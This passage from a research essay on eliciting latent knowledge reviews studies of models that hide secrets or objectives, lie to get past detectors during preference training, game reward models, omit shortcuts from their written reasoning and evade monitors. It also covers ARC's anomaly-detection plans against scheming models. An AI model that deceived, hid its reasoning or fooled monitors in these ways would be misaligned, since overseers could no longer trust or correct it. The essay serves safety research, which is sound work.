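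The method works when the model already treats the intended idea as the natural way to sort the data. Wen and colleagues showed this with a hypothetical person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked only which of two poems was better, and accuracy was no better than chance. The vault raises the same difficulty less obviously. If a model has a good picture of what people believe, labels that follow those beliefs could be as consistent and as easy to predict from one another as true labels.

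Canavan and colleagues, whose 2026 stress tests found no reliable method, tested data in which truth isn't the most prominent feature. They took pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which suggests that the damage depends on how prominent the distraction is. When they asked the model which political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

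They also tested whether a method trained almost entirely on safe computer commands can recognize malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them got an AUROC above 0.75. Surprisingly, a probe trained on an unrelated easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model.

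In a third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the arithmetic. Combining methods helped in some cases but didn't solve any of the three problems.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that whatever a model learns on easy questions will carry over to harder ones. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models from several families on some levels and tested them on others. Training helped significantly less as the gap between the training and test levels grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. A low score may only mean that the model lacks the skill, so it doesn't show that the model has begun to simulate people.

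*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make this generalization explicit. During training, it conditions a language model on how reliable the oversight is, across a range of levels. In deployment, it asks for the behavior that would suit an ideal evaluator. The method resembles the contest entries that relied on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, and the Alignment Research Center's counterexample to those entries, a model that extrapolates to a slightly better evaluator instead of to the truth, seems to apply to it too.

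Models often answer honestly where nobody can check, but no one can reliably predict when they will. This is a serious gap for the vault. Canavan and colleagues point out that where no correct labels exist, an elicitation method can fail without anyone noticing until the consequences are catastrophic.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In the experiments described so far, no model had anything to hide. Other researchers have trained models to deny what they know and compared black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which read or change its activations.

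Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and found that both kinds of method could recover the word. They followed it with a larger comparison. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained three families of models:

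- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never says the word.
- The side-constraint model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, and doesn't reveal what the instruction was.
- The user-gender model gives advice that fits a user of one gender and denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using one method at a time. The most successful was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another was to have that model write the user's next message instead of its own. Both methods are black-box, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time with the side-constraint and user-gender models on direct questions about the secret.

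The white-box methods included the logit lens, which shows what words a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. These methods helped the guesser in most settings, though less than prefilling did. They did not help when applied to the original models, apart from a slight clue in the side-constraint case, so the information came from what the models had learned.

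Cywiński and colleagues explain that reading activations did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, which leaves little in the activations to find. This was especially true of the Taboo model, against which nearly every method failed on direct questions. Asking for the word in another language worked better, since training had mainly suppressed the English one. This weakness of reading activations may matter less for the SmartVault, because the predictor can't forecast the camera image correctly without using its knowledge of the photograph.

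Some models in public use also conceal what they know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but sometimes gave correct ones, which indicates that they knew the facts. Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably: having the model continue text outside the usual chat format, showing it a few examples, and training it further on general examples of honesty. The strongest of these methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

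Detecting the false answers was even easier. A censored model asked to judge its own replies did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that required less compute. The censored models could therefore recognize a falsehood right after producing it, which fits the idea that their training had changed what they said more than what they knew.

### Hidden objectives

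A secret word is a single fact. Finding out what a model is aiming at is a more open-ended task, and in 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, turned it into a game. They trained a model at Anthropic to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things it knew users didn't want. (Reward models are the models that score a chatbot's replies in training.)

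The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on fictional documents describing these errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors that it read about in a prompt. When the researchers left out the documents, it exploited these unrewarded errors much less. What it had learned about its graders therefore affected its behavior in cases that training had never rewarded. They also trained it to hide its objective when questioned.

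Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model:

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature that pointed to the fictional documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilling, then a sparse-autoencoder feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then a search of the data for suspicious terms | 10 |
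| 4 | Questions and answers only | Never found the objective | More than 70 |

Team 3 succeeded without using its access to the model's internals, so the result is not a clear victory for methods that look inside the model. All three successful teams had the training data, in which one document in 10,000 described the fictional errors. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in team 1's solution, although the autoencoder did better in other cases. The game had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so its results don't support a confident ranking of the methods. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a copy of the model so that others can test methods on it.

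The game also differs from ELK in that the fourth team's main difficulty was working out what to ask. Anyone who asked about the fictional study that had first listed the errors would have got a full description, including all 52 errors. In ELK, the vault's owner already has the right question and needs an honest answer. A method could therefore do well in an audit by suggesting good questions but be of little use for ELK, or the reverse.

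In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behavior from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. The milder kind taught the model to give replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger kind also penalized replies that gave the behavior away.

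The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Simple black-box tools such as prefilling didn't improve on this, partly because the investigator used them badly. When another model generated a wide variety of prompts for each tool, the success rate rose to 58.0% for continuing raw text, 53.2% for writing the user's messages and 51.6% for prefilling. No white-box tool did as well overall.

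White-box tools did help with particular models. On one set, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by conversation, in eight with sparse autoencoders, and in 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words. Prefilling with many generated prompts found it in 15. But when Sheshadri and colleagues shifted a model's activations toward honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

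### The same methods on both kinds of model

The studies overlap less than one would like, because most researchers tested their methods on only one kind of model.

| Method | Reads activations? | Models with nothing to hide | Models trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labels from other cases | Yes | The best recovered 75% of the difference on hard questions for Mallen and colleagues; results were uneven for Roger and colleagues | They were a cheap way to detect the false answers of censored models for Cywiński |
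| Showing the model a few examples | No | With labels the model had produced itself, unreliable for Canavan and colleagues | Among the most reliable ways to get true answers from censored models |
| Further training on trusted examples | No | Probes beat it on three of the four tampering datasets | General honesty data worked well on censored models |
| Unsupervised search for consistent answers | Depends on the method | As good as correct labels for Wen and colleagues; easily distracted for Farquhar and colleagues | No test in these studies |
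| Prefilling, or continuing raw text | No | No test in these studies | Above 90% on two of three secrets with prefilling; little help on the hardest *AuditBench* models |
| Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens | Yes | No test in these studies | Useful for small secrets; little overall benefit in *AuditBench* |

In the rows that can be compared, probes and examples worked at least as well on censored models as on many models that weren't concealing anything. This gives some support to the view that motivation adds little. But the tasks were different, and well-known facts about Tiananmen may be easier to recover than the answer to a hard question, whatever the model. Canavan and colleagues say their tests don't cover AI systems that try to interfere with elicitation.

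*AuditBench* allows a fairer comparison, because its main results use the same base model and the same 14 behaviors. On models that had learned the behaviors from documents, white-box tools raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 points after the stronger training. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool, white-box or not, improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

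So training a model to conceal something can change which methods work. For continuing raw text, though, the way a model had acquired its behavior mattered more than how strongly it had been trained to deny it. This method worked about as well on document-trained models after the stronger training (82.6%) as after the milder training (86.6%), but it helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations.

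These differences don't measure motivation, because training that penalizes confessions may teach a model to avoid certain sentences without giving it any reason to avoid them. The earlier argument's test was whether a model would answer differently if it judged that people could check. None of these experiments held the evidence fixed while varying whether a check seemed likely, so they can't distinguish a planner that lies from a model that has only learned a habit of denial.

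### Concealment that nobody trained

A model that learned to conceal something without being deliberately trained to might be harder to investigate than these models. Training on a narrow set of examples tends to leave obvious traces. In an early draft of their comparison, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the Taboo and user-gender models almost entirely on material about the secret. This biased the models' activations toward the secret and made white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. They had to mix in ten times as much unrelated conversation to prevent this. A secret that emerged over long, ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network, and the training data might contain no document that stated it.

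A hidden aim that a model picked up by accident might also be easier to uncover in some respects. The researchers attacked their models with questions designed to extract a confession and trained them to resist. A model with an accidental aim wouldn't necessarily have had this practice. Marks and colleagues warn that training a model to hide its objective may be unrealistic, and that their fictional documents may have made the game too easy for the teams that had the data.

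Whether these techniques work may also depend on why the model conceals something. Having a model write the user's side of a conversation may work because training has taught it to keep secrets only on the assistant's side. A model that concealed something to protect an aim would have reason to do so in any format where it recognized a threat to that aim. Prefilling might still reveal what it is hiding, since the model doesn't choose its opening words, but Marks and colleagues expect that this too may stop working as models get better at keeping secrets.

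Their own model comes closest to concealing something for a purpose. One of the 52 fictional errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flaws in training might have affected a model's behavior. Hiding its objective therefore helped the model pursue that objective, although the researchers also trained the model directly to hide it. The model would still describe the fictional study to anyone who asked about it by name. A more capable model with the same objective might realize that this answer would also reveal it.

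## Whether elicited knowledge stays accurate once it is rewarded

Most experiments so far have ended once researchers extracted a model's knowledge and evaluated the result. The vault proposal would also make the reporter's answers part of the score, then search for the plan that scores best. A reporter that was accurate before the search may be wrong about the plan the search picks.

### A reporter that is right 95% of the time

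Suppose the search considers 10,000 plans. In 9,000 of them the diamond stays where it is, and people rate the best-looking of these at 92 out of 100. The other 1,000 end with a theft and a faked picture, and people rate each of those at 99. The reporter correctly answers whether the diamond is still there for 95% of each kind of plan, and a "no" sets a plan's score to zero.

The reporter wrongly rejects 450 sound plans, which does little harm because thousands remain. It correctly rejects 950 of the fakes, but the other 50 keep their 99 points. The search therefore picks one of those 50 and the vault carries it out, even though the reporter judged 9,500 of the 10,000 plans correctly.

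Raising the reporter's accuracy helps less than one might expect. If its errors on the 1,000 fakes are independent of one another, the results are:

| Accuracy on fakes | Fakes expected to pass | Chance that the search picks a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | About 10% |

With a million fakes instead of 1,000, even the reporter in the bottom row would let about 100 through. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A reporter might catch every taped photograph but miss every altered recording, and the outcome would then depend on whether the search ever reaches an altered one. Either way, the reporter's accuracy on the highest-scoring plans is what matters, and a test on randomly chosen plans hardly measures it.

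Much of the damage comes from the seven extra points that people give a good fake. Suppose people only pass or fail each video, all 10,000 videos pass, and the vault picks at random among the plans the reporter accepts. The reporter accepts 8,550 sound plans and 50 fakes, so the vault picks a fake about 0.6% of the time. However, the vault no longer looks for the best defense.

Some wrong answers may not be the reporter's fault. If the predictor itself has missed the theft, only a better predictor would help.

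Training a policy usually applies less optimization pressure than this search, because the policy tries only a sample of possible outputs and changes gradually. But training, unlike the search, can change the model that produces the report.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences a language model's reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks the app's AI whether anything unusual has happened. A reply counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background facts.

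Cundy and Gleave assume that cheap labelers can't spot lies and tend to prefer them, while expensive labelers can spot lies and prefer the truth but cost too much to label everything. They therefore used true labels for only 5% of the data and trained a probe on them. The probe screened the remaining replies, and a simulated expensive labeler reviewed those it flagged. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie the probe missed earned 2, and a lie it caught earned −1.

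A successful lie therefore earned more than the truth, just as the photograph over the lens earns more than the trap. Cundy and Gleave point out that the best possible policy under these rewards lies whenever it can get away with it. Getting away with it takes some skill, though. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

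A model that lies carelessly earns less than the 1 point for honesty whenever *d* is above one third. At *d* = 0.7 it earns −0.1, while a model that has learned which lies go undetected earns 2.

Cundy and Gleave mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question, a reward model scores them, and training favors those with the higher scores. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of replies and never tries out its own, so it has little chance to discover which lies work. Three of the trained models show the range of outcomes:

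| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. More than 85% of the model's replies were then lies, and almost all of them got past the detector used in training. At those detection rates, lies that weren't tailored to the detector should have earned less reward than honest replies, so the model had probably learned to tailor them. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

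The outcome also depended on how strongly training held the model to its starting point. GRPO maximizes

*R* − β*D*,

where *R* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought the lying close to zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of replies were undetected lies. When it caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

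The penalty weakens the incentive to lie without removing it. Under perfect optimization, the odds of one reply against another are the reference model's odds multiplied by *e*^(Δ*R*/β), where Δ*R* is the difference in reward. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so its odds are multiplied by about 7 if β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1, the usual setting in the experiment. The penalty then keeps the model honest only if the reference model almost never produces a lie that would pass. The reference model here was not ideal, because Cundy and Gleave had fine-tuned it on the replies that labelers preferred, which included undetected lies.

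If the incentive to lie was always there, the 8% needs an explanation. Cundy and Gleave suggest that with a good detector, the reward model was trained on too few successful lies to learn to reward them. In a follow-up that supports this, they trained another reward model directly on the true scores, as a stand-in for a more capable one, and the policies generally lied more at any given detection rate. So the honesty depended partly on the reward model's failure to learn the reward correctly. Honesty could become less reliable with larger models, which need fewer examples to learn a pattern, though detectors also tend to improve with scale. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across the three model sizes they compared, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

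More encouragingly, in the model that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above honest replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Training had produced replies that passed the test without removing every sign of deception from the activations.

The detector always read the activations of the original model, which training never altered. The policy could therefore change only the text it presented to a fixed detector, which makes the experiment closer to the vault's search than it may seem. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if training could also reshape the activations. It also used a single dataset, in which the correct answer was always in the prompt. An expensive labeler could in principle have judged any reply, whereas ELK is about questions that no labeler can judge.

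### Rewarding a probe for true claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the reward itself and got a better result. They wanted Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to hallucinate less, that is, to present fewer false claims as fact. A stronger model with web search checked the claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict the stronger model's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Another probe scored whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the problem, and this score was the main part of the reward.

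The whole procedure reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. The other 48 came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it. Fixing the false claims accounted for 13 of those points, and the other 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate. Without the insertions, the trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before training, so it wasn't avoiding errors just by making fewer claims.

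Prasad and colleagues thought the reward probes might become less accurate on the trained model, since training had optimized against them. They therefore ran the probes on both the trained model's activations and the original's, and the success rates were essentially the same. In another test, they sampled up to 256 retractions and corrections from the untrained model for each false claim and used the probes to help pick one. The success rate kept rising with the number of candidates, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated the candidates in writing. This is a small example of latent knowledge, because the activations contained a better ranking than the model could state. The probes also remained useful under a search, although 256 candidates is a very small search compared with the vault's.

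The two studies differ most in how much they rewarded successful deception. In Cundy and Gleave's study, it earned twice as much reward as the truth. In Prasad and colleagues' study, a bad correction that fooled the probe could earn no more than a good one with the same probe score, so the model had less to gain from looking for ways to fool it. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probe, and they accept that further optimization might change this. They trained the model for only 360 steps and used a frozen copy of it to score the text. Their evaluation also relied on the same stronger model that had supplied the labels, although people audited its verdicts. A model that states a false date because it is unsure isn't trying to conceal anything, so the result is only weak evidence about models that are.

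### A separate reward for confessing

If training penalizes a model for reporting truthfully, one remedy is to remove the penalty. OpenAI announced a method for this in December 2025, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes as a proof of concept. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the objectives the answer should have met, says whether the answer met each one, and mentions any doubts or judgment calls. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

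Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task and earned 1 point for the answer. The judge awards another point if it accepts the confession. It accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. The model's expected total is then:

| | Admit cheating | Deny cheating |
|---|---|---|
| An admission forfeits the point for the answer | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = **1.5** |
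| The two rewards are separate | 1 + 0.9 = **1.9** | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a model could fool the judge that scores its confessions, but argues that honesty will usually be the easiest way to score well. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training favors fooling the grader. Once the model has cheated, though, admitting it is easy. The model can point to where it cheated, and the judge can check one stated fault much more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

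One test of this used a deliberately weak judge on writing tasks that specified how many words each sentence should have. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit that, so during training the judge became less accurate at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence that the separation matters, because the model learned to mislead the judge in its answers but confess to it honestly.

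Later tests used situations unlike those in training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that it had therefore failed an objective, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results varied, and in one test, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose, its confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them. Models were also more likely to miss faults caused by confusion than intentional ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the main problem were a wish to hide things.

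Whether this would work for ELK's hard cases depends on the judge. The judge doesn't need to know the right answers, so OpenAI can use the method across ordinary training tasks, but the judge can reward only admissions it understands. Suppose the tampering with the vault is so intricate that the judge accepts a true account of it 80% of the time, and accepts "nothing is wrong" 99% of the time. Denial then earns more, even with separate rewards. A model that confesses only what the judge would conclude anyway is a human simulator. Separating the rewards keeps the truth from lowering the model's task reward, but it doesn't give the judge the information it lacks. That wasn't a problem in the word-count experiment, because anyone could have found the truth by counting.

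The separation also conflicts with the reason for wanting an honest reporter in the vault, which is that the owner wants a "no" to count against the plan. If one trained model both chose the plan and reported on it, counting the "no" would bring back the top row of the table. Christiano and colleagues' design avoids this conflict by leaving the choice to a plain search, though the search can still find the plans that the reporter is wrong about. Barak and colleagues describe confessions as a way to report misbehavior after it happens, not to prevent it.

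### Penalties on written reasoning

Google has described a case in which training accidentally penalized openness. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the safety work on one such model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well.

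According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the frequency of mentions stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

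These figures measure different things. If the 26% rise means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. On that reading, the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46, and the number it discussed fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

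Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found something similar in 2025, as Cundy and Gleave recount. When Baker's team penalized a model for writing plans to cheat, its reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors, as quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's blog review of Google's model.

Written reasoning resembles latent knowledge in that it can contain facts about what a model is doing that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that a simple monitor could use this reasoning to catch cheating very effectively. But written reasoning isn't latent knowledge in the strict sense, because the model writes it, and a penalty can change what a model writes without changing what it knows. The vault's predictor, by contrast, can't lose its information about the photograph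 without forecasting the camera image less accurately. Google's result is therefore a warning about rewarding what a model says, and only indirect evidence about rewarding a probe.

The written reasoning is also incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An omission doesn't always make the reasoning misleading. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint still counted as faithful on other measures.

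Newer models also have more control over their written reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI tested whether models could alter their reasoning when told to. With reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one simulation that Exame reports, a monitoring model missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many cases this comparison included or why the monitor did worse.

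Difficult tasks may limit this control. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Written reasoning is probably most like latent knowledge when the model has to write down the relevant facts to do its task, just as the predictor has to represent the photograph to do its own.

### Conditions for rewarding a report

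Some evidence supports rewarding elicited knowledge when a false report can earn no more than a true one and people or a judge can easily verify a true report. If deception earns more reward, the evidence supports rewarding elicited knowledge only with a detector that catches well over 90% of lies on outputs like those the trained model will produce, and with limits on how far training can explore or move from an honest starting model. Cundy and Gleave also recommend extra monitoring that isn't used in training. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model seems sensible too, but their deceptive models show that it isn't sufficient.

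The vault's original design meets almost none of these conditions. The photograph scores higher than a real defense, the search covers as many plans as possible, and nobody can label the cases that matter most. Developers could change the scoring, as in the pass-or-fail example, or search less thoroughly. They could also retrain the reporter on each new kind of deception, but only if somebody could recognize it.

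None of this refutes the hope that a worst-case solution exists. Cundy and Gleave's rewards favored lies that their detector missed, so the policies that lied did what they were rewarded for. Nobody has built a reporter that conveys whatever the predictor knows, so none has been tested under optimization. Refuting the hope would require showing that every training method fails for some possible predictor, and the failure of one probe on one dataset falls far short of that.

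The successes don't show that the hope is justified either. They come from cases where someone could check the truth, and Prasad and colleagues optimized against their probes for only a few hundred steps. Even a long record of success would be evidence only about the models researchers had trained, while the worst-case claim covers every predictor that training might produce. Covering the rest would require an argument about how the method works.

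## Whether the two framings recommend different research

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research plan is the best reason to think that the classification of ELK doesn't matter in practice. ARC is trying to develop general arguments about how models compute their answers, and Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes two possible uses for ELK within that plan. ELK could help with outer alignment by letting the reward draw on what the model knows. It could also help with alignment robustness, which means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want on inputs unlike those in training. Hilton's standard example of a robustness failure is deceptive alignment. An honest reporter would help there because developers could check whether the model's beliefs are consistent with its actions being helpful.

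### One kind of explanation for both uses

ARC hopes to use heuristic explanations for both purposes. These would explain a neural network's behavior in a mathematical form that an algorithm can find and use. They resemble the proofs engineers use to verify ordinary software, but ARC considers proof too strict a standard for neural networks.

Eric Neyman of ARC gives a small example in *Competing with sampling* (2025). A circuit outputs 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1, and each input is 1 half the time. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so someone who treats the pairs as independent would estimate that the circuit outputs 1 a sixteenth of the time. The right answer is an eighth, because both pairs contain *x*₂. A heuristic explanation would include this shared input, and an algorithm could use it to correct the estimate without running the circuit. For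 a large network, the explanation might be as big as the network and just as hard for people to read. ARC would like to build it up during training, using no more compute than the training itself.

One application is low probability estimation. *Low probability estimation in language models* (2024) defines it as efficiently estimating

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1]

for inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*, even when the probability is too small to detect by sampling. *M* is the model, and *C* is a detector that returns 1 if an output has some property, such as being catastrophic. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, and that each holds one time in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about three million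 runs in all.

This application serves alignment robustness. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Waiting for a failure during testing in 2026 would not catch this model, but an estimate based on its internal structure might.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the application closest to ELK. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced it with the example of the diamond and the cameras. Developers would find an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond across a trusted set of cases where nobody tampered with anything. That explanation would include the fact that the diamond is actually there. If the model later predicted the same picture for a different reason, the detector would flag the case. The same check might expose a deceptively aligned model when it acted against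 its developers, so this application could serve both of Hilton's aims.

Neyman describes how to train on the result. If *A*(*x*) is 1 when an output looks safe for an unusual reason, developers would minimize the average of

max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}.

A real defense of the diamond scores 0. An open theft scores 1 because *C* detects it, and a photograph placed over the camera lens scores 1 because *A* detects it. Such an objective rewards good outcomes only when they come about for the right reasons. Shah thought ELK counted as outer alignment if the objective had this property.

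### Obstacles and changes of plan

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to doubt that the plan would work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) he imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI shoots down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could flag the photograph without also flagging the robot battle, when even a new model of drill might set it off.

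ARC's proposed answer relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If someone deletes half of the AI's actions from a plan to fake the pictures, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest defense might lose the diamond, but the pictures would still match. Matolcsi considers the idea clever but points out that it fails if the robber is also attacking the cameras. Half of an honest defense would then protect only some of the cameras, so the pictures would no longer match.

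He has a different doubt about deceptive models. A schemer that behaves well to gain power, and later attacks to gain power, has arguably acted for its usual reason both times. If reasons are defined broadly enough for the detector to ignore the robots, it might also ignore the attack.

Low probability estimation has trouble with well-hidden triggers. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi discusses Christiano's old example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a specific enormous number. Nobody can yet compute those factors, so any distribution that developers write down assigns the factors almost no probability, and the estimated risk is too small for training to act on. Developers might instead try to extract the model's own estimate of how likely the trigger is to appear, but Matolcsi observes that getting a scheming model to reveal a belief is more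 or less the original ELK problem.

The greatest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is about facts that have no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training text did. If an explanation may assume such facts, it might also assume that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, and that assumption could conceal deception.

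Christiano answered this in 2026, after returning to ARC as executive director. ARC now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only if they concern data from outside it. It would also prefer these facts to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", rather than about as complicated as the model itself, like "this model always behaves nicely". This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, but it does not resolve the problem of false alarms, which Hilton had counted among the objections that concerned him most.

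ARC's plan has since changed in a way that bears on the two framings. Mike Winer of ARC (2026) describes a pipeline that tracks how a model's structure forms during training, uses that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and trains the model to lower the estimate. Anomaly detection is now optional. Winer thinks the pipeline would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly "on the back burner". He calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the agenda. That question includes how to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that persuade the user that the world has improved.

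Although both aims use the same tools, doing low probability estimation first favors one of them, because it takes the catastrophe detector *C* as given. Suppose the vault would lose the diamond in plain view once in a million nights and lose it behind a photograph once in a hundred, and *C* can't detect a loss that a photograph hides. A perfect estimator would then report a risk of one in a million. Someone who regards ELK as a missing piece of the reward therefore has more reason to object to postponing the work on photographs than someone mainly worried about a model that waits for 2032, as long as *C* would recognize the eventual attack.

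Neither group has a working tool yet. ARC has methods that beat sampling on networks with random weights, and Hilton has announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve them. Trained networks are much harder. Christiano (2026) says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and he puts its chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

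### Five choices

The argument that the two framings recommend different research starts with the decisions researchers make when they design a project. The entries below show which choice each framing tends to favor.

| Choice | ELK as a missing piece of the reward | ELK as a problem about the model | A project that shows the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
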